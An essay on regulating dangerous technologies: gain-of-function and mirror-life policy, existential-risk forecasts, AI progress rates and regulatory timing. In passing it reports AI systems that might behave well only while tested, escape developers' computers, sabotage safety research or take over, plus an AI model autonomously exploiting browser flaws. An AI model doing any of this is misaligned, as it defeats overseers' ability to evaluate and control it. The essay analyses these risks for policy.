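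The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy and suspended federal funding in the meantime. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers only projects that have a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences".

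A project that might produce such an outcome needs a review by a new national body, which should normally take no more than 90 days. The policy requires this review only if experts expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it exempts experiments where the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. This threshold resembles Gardiner's demand for a credible threat, though officials still have to decide what counts as trivial. Scientists who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result may lose federal funding for up to five years.

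Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. About 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold until the new system is running, and roughly half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

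The tuberculosis projects show that the policy extends well beyond ruin. Its definition of serious consequences includes a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which is recoverable. The case for a ban is much stronger for work that might create a fast-spreading, highly lethal virus, because nobody could contain such a virus once it had infected a few cities. For slower or treatable diseases, Segal's alternative seems more sensible.

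The policy also leaves a large gap because a laboratory without federal funding can ignore it, although doing so may hurt its chances of getting that funding later. Stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria do not exist, and scientists may need another 10 to 30 years to make one, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026). The concern comes from the shape of biological molecules, many of which can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror organism would reverse both.

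An immune system recognises bacteria partly by fitting its own molecules to theirs, and it may not be able to do this with the mirror-image molecules of mirror bacteria. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might therefore evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally helps immune cells recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system usually clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. Outdoors, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them.

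The same mismatch would hinder mirror bacteria, because they could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. Adamala and colleagues believe mirror bacteria could still find enough nutrients that have no handedness. They admit that their analysis is uncertain, and nobody has observed how an immune system responds to a mirror organism. Still, several steps of the argument rest on measured properties of molecules, which makes the threat far more credible than an unexplained fear of new genes. Most of the authors were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

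Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients but not forests and oceans. Adamala and colleagues asked funders to refuse such projects and proposed controls on a few essential precursors, including complete mirror genomes. They wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs and can be produced without mirror bacteria.

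Mirror life therefore meets Gardiner's conditions for maximin better than almost anything else. Its probability is unknown, its worst outcome is intolerable, and people would give up little by forgoing it. Sunstein might call the choice to forgo it trivial because people would lose so little, but that choice still has to be enforced.

So far, scientists have gone further than lawmakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by late 2025 leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and that Germany's biosafety committee had supported the main findings. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous research and denies it federal money. But Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against such work, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it now. Part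 of the difficulty is deciding where useful mirror chemistry ends and building an organism begins.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists. They see few reliable warning signs that would let governments tighten rules gradually, and defence might become impossible as soon as someone succeeds. They urge the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising, and warn that cooperating only with allies might provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid.

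### What made the Asilomar pause workable?

Scientists who observed the 1974 pause gave up little, because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and they had already planned a meeting to decide what should follow. Only a few laboratories could do the work, many of the researchers knew one another, and most depended on public grants that NIH could withdraw. Berg wrote in 2008 that the participants came mainly from public institutions and could speak freely, whereas commercial interests would make a similar agreement harder today.

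Even then, the pause did not bind everyone. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was building a secret programme to develop biological weapons with the same techniques. A voluntary pause protects people only from those who join it. This limitation matters more for an organism that could spread from any country than for a local accident.

The biologists could also test their fears easily, but flu researchers had no ethical way to find out whether a bird flu virus that spreads among ferrets would spread among people. They voluntarily stopped their experiments for a year from January 2012, and supporters and critics of the work still disagreed when it resumed. With mirror life, researchers can safely study how single molecules affect immune cells, but testing the whole organism would create the danger they want to assess.

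Like these organisms, an advanced AI system that escaped control might copy itself, and the result might be impossible to reverse. But it would need working computers, which people own and can switch off, whereas a bacterium finds its own food. Private companies do most of the leading work on AI and compete for customers, so they have more to lose from a pause than Berg's colleagues did.

However, although bacteria can evolve past a safeguard, they cannot plan an escape by studying the people who built it or waiting for a better moment. NIH could relax its rules because bacteria that were weak in tests were also weak everywhere else. A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which would make the kind of evidence that ended the Asilomar restrictions much harder to obtain.

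## Do estimates of extinction risk set AI apart?

If AI were far more likely than climate change, nuclear war or an engineered plague to end humanity, that alone might justify stricter rules for it. Published estimates tend to rank AI as the most likely of these to cause extinction. But nearly all the estimates are personal judgements, because there are no past human extinctions to count.

Asteroids are an exception. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* cites a 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century.

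The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known figures for the other dangers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with people's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He meant these only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the figures for climate change and pandemics are too high.

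In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord concluded that none of the risk estimates had changed much. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen, because forecasts of emissions and climate sensitivity had become less alarming, and that the danger from nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For AI, he saw changes in both directions. Companies were racing each other, but governments had begun to pay attention, and the leading systems were language models, which had been trained on a great deal of text about human values and were not built to pursue goals. That last point is less reassuring now, because developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

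### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually good at predicting events over the next year or two. It hoped that people with different strengths would reach better estimates by debating each other. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

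Participants first made their forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid for persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

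Specialists and superforecasters barely changed their estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist ended by putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. They disagreed most about AI, where the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Individual answers varied far more. According to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 5th percentile for AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

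*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

The format may also have been at fault. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, said that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account and reports that the organisers also asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in all areas, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for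 extinction rose only to 1%, so most of them evidently doubted that such a system would kill everyone.

The specialists were not a representative sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About half the specialists dropped out before the end.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had come due, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with events. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But across all subjects the groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on short-term questions were no more or less worried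 about extinction than people who did badly. The results therefore give no particular reason to trust the superforecasters on AI, and the specialists' better record on AI progress doesn't show that their 3% estimate of extinction risk is right.

### Surveys and forecasts since the tournament

The largest survey is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

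Results like these depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people who chose to attend an event at Harvard, and their median answer was around 50%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the danger makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to choose to learn about it.

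More recent forecasts are no closer to agreement. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) asked experts to forecast the pace and effects of AI. About half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026) reported this figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

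Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a still more alarming judgement in Toronto in November 2026. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he compared the odds to a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he said in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had changed his mind partly because AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

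Less than two weeks before the lecture, Steckler (2026) argued in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He took recent cases of AI agents hacking companies seriously but doubted that they were early steps towards overthrowing governments. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks today's AI is too unreliable to take over, though he expects this unreliability to protect us less over time. Christiano's experience lends considerable weight to his view of AI progress but less to his view of how armies and governments would respond, the part Steckler disputes.

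### How steady is the ranking?

The table gives medians for the tournament and the survey. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Respondents | Date | Outcome and time horizon | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tournament specialists, each on their own field | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | – |
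| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent loss of power, no date | 5% | – | – | – |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% | – | – | – |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within 10 years | above 10% | – | – | – |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within 3 years, at full speed | about 50% | – | – | – |
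| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within 1 year | about 10% | – | – | – |

The rows measure different things. People might survive a takeover, although a permanent one would still be an existential catastrophe. The specialists' figure for engineered pandemics is especially weak because only seven of them answered the final survey, as Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

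AI ranks highest in every row that compares dangers, but the order of the other dangers varies. Ord and the specialists rank engineered pandemics above nuclear war, while the superforecasters rank nuclear war well above engineered pandemics. The specialists' estimate for AI is eight times the superforecasters', but both groups consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

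The ranking varies less than the estimates, partly because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for other dangers. General pessimism raises all of a person's estimates, so it has little effect on how that person ranks the dangers. A bias that affects only AI could change the ranking. Someone who joins the field because AI frightens them will probably rank it first, but this is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' ranking, since most of them were not very worried.

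The ranking of risks also depends on the outcome. The superforecasters gave nuclear war about a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and AI about 2%. AI stands out mainly as a possible cause of extinction, perhaps because it might deliberately pursue survivors, whereas a war or a plague would probably not reach some remote islands.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard all estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and that a number is not a reason unless somebody can explain how it was derived.

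Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible sources for estimates of extinction risk from AI. The first is past events, which insurers use to estimate the risk of accidents, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is theory, such as the physics astronomers use to calculate the danger from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions controlling it will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

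A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates for very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. The second might report a one-in-a-million danger as 1%, ten thousand times too high. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for a standard scoring rule to show reliably that the first is better.

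The task could be easier than in the example, where only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. Roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and all of them concerned events that rare. That is still a lot, and skill at predicting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

Estimates can also depend on the format in which people give them. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but even a much smaller effect could greatly change a figure like 0.38%.

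The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that regulators often act without exact numbers, for example on pandemics and climate change. American radiation limits are another example. He added that if governments could act only on beliefs that no reasonable person rejects, many existing laws would have to be repealed.

Tokson also thinks forecasters have more to work with than Narayanan and Kapoor say. He divides the scenario into three steps: somebody builds AI that surpasses people in general ability, its goals turn out to conflict with theirs, and it destroys or displaces them. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess, one AI system meant to sort data found that deleting it was fastest, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. A forecaster could estimate the probability of each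 step and multiply the results.

The precedents show that each step could happen, which helps make the threat credible, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is. If a forecaster can only narrow the probability of each of the three steps to between 10% and 50%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts put the danger at 10% or more, but in the 2023 survey the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

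Tokson is right that regulators can act without a precise probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probabilities are mostly guesses. They disagree less about policy than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help whether the danger is large or negligible, and Tokson's example of a good first step is a bill imposing basic safety requirements on developers. They do disagree about restricting AI development itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would probably increase existential risk. As a reader of their essay pointed out, that forecast is surprisingly confident given their view that nobody can forecast this risk reliably.

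### Does disagreement make caution more or less reasonable?

A government that gave equal weight to the specialists and the superforecasters would average their medians for AI and get about 1.7%. If it gave the specialists only a tenth of the weight, the average would still be 0.64%, well above the superforecasters' own median. A few credible people who are very worried can keep an average high, so wide disagreement usually favours caution in an expected-value calculation.

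But disagreement about the risk is not evidence of danger. If months of argument change nobody's mind, the estimates may reflect the people who made them more than they reflect AI, and a government that relied on them would be giving power to whoever named the largest number. The case for taking the threat seriously has to rest on a credible account of how AI could cause extinction. If there is one, the disagreement means that AI meets Gardiner's first condition for maximin, that the probabilities be missing or very unreliable. It does not show that people would give up little by being cautious.

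Even the superforecasters' figure is alarming, since a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million deaths on average. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the true figure might be thousands of times lower. At one in a million, the average is 8,000 deaths, which still justifies monitoring and research but would be a weak argument for stopping a technology that might save many more lives.

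A low estimate may also assume that governments will act. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the overall chance of extinction, so one who expected strict regulation to work could give a low number and still think regulation essential. Christiano's estimates are more useful here because he separates full-speed development from a slower path. Regulators most need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the danger, and Williams suggests collecting forecasts under different policies in future tournaments.

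## Does the speed of AI progress justify acting earlier?

A government that cannot trust the estimates of extinction risk can safely wait for better evidence only if there will still be time to act. Someone has to notice a harm, find its cause and put a remedy in place. If AI changes a great deal in the meantime, the remedy may come too late or be designed for systems no longer in use.

Computer security provides a small example. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then attack people who haven't installed it. This used to take a skilled person a lot of time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe an offline experiment in which an AI model that anyone can download did this without human help, breaking into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about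 $1,000 each. Users who install fixes as quickly as they used to are now in more danger.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the wider problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

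Precaution is one response, but Collingridge himself preferred a kind of careful trial and error, in which people choose flexible designs, move in small steps and limit the damage from mistakes. He wanted innovation to go no faster than people could learn from it, and he advised against technologies that made this impossible.

Rapid progress leaves less time between when a technology's effects are still unknown and when society depends on it. But speed could also help a regulator who waits, because a year brings more evidence than it would in a slower field. That evidence requires researchers to study new systems as fast as companies build them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

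### How fast is AI improving?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If a government takes three years to draft, debate and pass a law, the computing power sold each quarter will grow about sixteenfold in that time at the rate since 2024.

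Sales figures cover only new chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (January 2026) estimated that the total capacity of all AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, but found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

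None of these figures measures what AI can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon by how long tasks take human experts. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent may finish them much sooner.

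Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's data showed the horizon doubling about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had not published horizons for several newer models.

The table shows how much each measure would grow during three years of law-making if these rates continued.

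| Measure | Approximate doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 16-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 7 months | 35-fold |
| Computation used to train notable models | 6 months | 80-fold |
| 50% time horizon on software tasks | 4 months | 360-fold |

The last row doesn't mean that AI would become 360 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

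Most of the tasks are also ones that a computer can mark. METR included more open-ended work in its November 2026 update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The trends are therefore good evidence of very rapid progress on well-defined problems and weaker evidence about work that needs judgement.

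### Can AI speed up its own development?

People and AI systems now work on the same experiments, so it is hard even to define the share of AI research that AI does. METR has instead estimated how much AI speeds up the research, spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary of the result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, and AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

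If the pace of research has doubled and AI is responsible for four-fifths of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so the four-fifths figure does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. The estimate of the pace is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

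A small pilot study of one task points the same way. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Better AI could help researchers build still better AI, which could accelerate progress. Suppose an advance takes twelve months and doubles the speed of research. If every later advance requires the same amount of work and doubles the speed again, the next one takes six months, the one after that three, and ten advances fit into two years. But later advances may be harder. If each requires twice as much work as the one before, each still takes twelve months, and ten take ten years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D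 Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate compressed into months.

Several things might limit how much AI speeds up AI research. If coding takes up half of researchers' time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding can only double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about work other than coding. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and they compete for them with paying customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that customers' demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. Choosing what to investigate may be harder to automate than coding. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that when leading AI agents tried to do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

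METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But according to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. A government that plans for today's pace could easily have less time than it expects.

### Why faster growth can favour slower adoption

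In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) showed that rapid progress can be a reason to wait before adopting AI, even though a year's delay then means giving up greater benefits.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, since a more capable system can do more harm when people misuse it.

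At the start, nobody knows whether this disaster will happen. If it is going to, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without it is weak evidence that it never will. Suppose people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and that such a disaster would take ten years on average to appear. After ten years without one, their estimate should fall to about 8%, and after thirty years to about 1%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

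A sector should switch when its immediate gain is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. If that loss starts at *L* a year and grows at a rate *g*, its total present value is *L* / (ρ − *g*), where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. With ρ at 5%, the total is about 33 times *L* if the loss grows by 2% a year, and 100 times *L* if it grows by 4%.

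Suppose the new technology currently produces 50% more than the old one. The old technology improves by 1% a year, the chance of disaster is 1% a year, and a sector using the new technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, a planner should allow it wherever the potential damage is less than 2.5 times the sector's output. If it improves by 4% a year, the limit falls to 1.5 times, so fewer sectors should switch.

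Delay also loses a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is fast, because more of that value lies in the future. At a 5% discount rate, a year's delay loses about 3% of the total value if growth is 2%, and about 1% if growth is 4%.

The example assumes that the new technology's present lead is the same in both cases. In practice, faster growth also widens the lead, which makes switching more attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that faster growth can increase adoption early on but always reduces it after a certain date, which comes sooner when growth is faster.

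Their result depends on damage growing as fast as benefits, which is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for minor errors that better systems stop making. They also assume that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. AI companies fund some of their research from sales, so slower adoption might slow the research too. Delay would then mean losing more benefits, but the danger would also grow more slowly.

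### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms simply by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He considers what happens if people instead discover harms only by using AI, so that wider use reveals them sooner.

His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4. If half the possible users adopt AI in the first period and it is harmful, regulators have a 50% chance of finding out before the second. If everyone adopts it, they are certain to find out. The table shows the undiscounted expected total for both periods if regulators make the best available choice in the second.

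| Adoption in the first period | Total if regulators can reverse it | Total if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two-thirds | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If regulators can reverse adoption, they should let everyone use AI at once, because this brings the benefits and reveals whether AI is harmful. Full adoption is worthwhile even if the chance of harm is 30%. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2, but the expected gain in the second is 0.7 because regulators will know by then whether to continue. If they can't reverse adoption, the best choice in the original example is to keep a third of users from adopting AI until more evidence arrives.

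Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and threats to cybersecurity. His argument works well for many of these, because a school that tries a chatbot for a term will learn things that laboratory tests could not reveal. The argument applies poorly to an existential catastrophe, which people can learn about only from smaller failures that come first. Even if such failures occurred, a new model might replace the old one before anyone understood them, and the lessons might not carry over.

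### Do institutions set the pace?

In both economic models, AI does harm only where people adopt it. If adoption is slow, society may have much more time to respond than the measures of AI progress suggest.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but companies still have to test new drugs in clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. A hospital that tests a system for years before relying on it gives doctors a chance to find its faults while few patients are at risk.

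This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and power grids, but weaker for uses that need nobody's permission, such as a criminal using AI to break into browsers. Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat every delay as a useful safeguard, because they want to reform slow institutions, including those that test drugs.

The argument doesn't cover dangers that arise inside laboratories before release. A company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers or outside regulators. If an agent escaped from the company's computers or sabotaged its safety research, the harm would begin before customers such as hospitals adopted the system. Agents can also affect outsiders who never chose to use them. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

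Outside checks on laboratories can be slow too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, when Anthropic had newer models.

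Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously and want better measurements to give early warning of it. They also favour other defences alongside slow adoption. Their argument is a good reason to expect some time to correct mistakes in how hospitals and businesses use AI, but not to expect the same if a system becomes dangerous while its developer is still testing it. The speed of AI research is a good reason to act on that danger before the evidence is complete.

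### Rules that go out of date

Rapid progress also makes it harder to act early, because detailed rules become obsolete. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the period in which ChatGPT appeared.

The finished Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, or about 94 times the threshold. A fixed threshold can miss dangerous models because better training methods let developers get the same abilities with less computation.

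The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law. A government that starts early can risk choosing the wrong number if officials can correct it within months, but if every correction takes another three years, the rule may never keep up with AI progress.

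## Does the generality of AI call for a different kind of regulation?

Even if officials could update a rule every month, they would still have to decide what it covers, which is hard when one product has thousands of uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that helped engineers move large software systems, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The same model can also advise on biology and operate a computer. Economists call something people use across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing, a general-purpose technology, and AI is becoming one.

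A power reactor has one main job, and its designers know before construction what fuel it will use, how hot it should run and which pumps and pipes could fail. Their list of possible failures is never perfect, but they know what kind of accident to plan for. The engineers at Fukushima had planned for a tsunami, though not for one as high as the one that hit the plant.

AI developers choose a model's training data and method, but not each ability that results. They find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards, and they can miss abilities they didn't think to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

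### Why a safety case needs a stated use

Regulators of dangerous machines often ask for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf thinks general AI models don't fit this method, and compares them with aircraft in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Aviation regulators certify a particular design under particular airworthiness rules, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a city street in snow.

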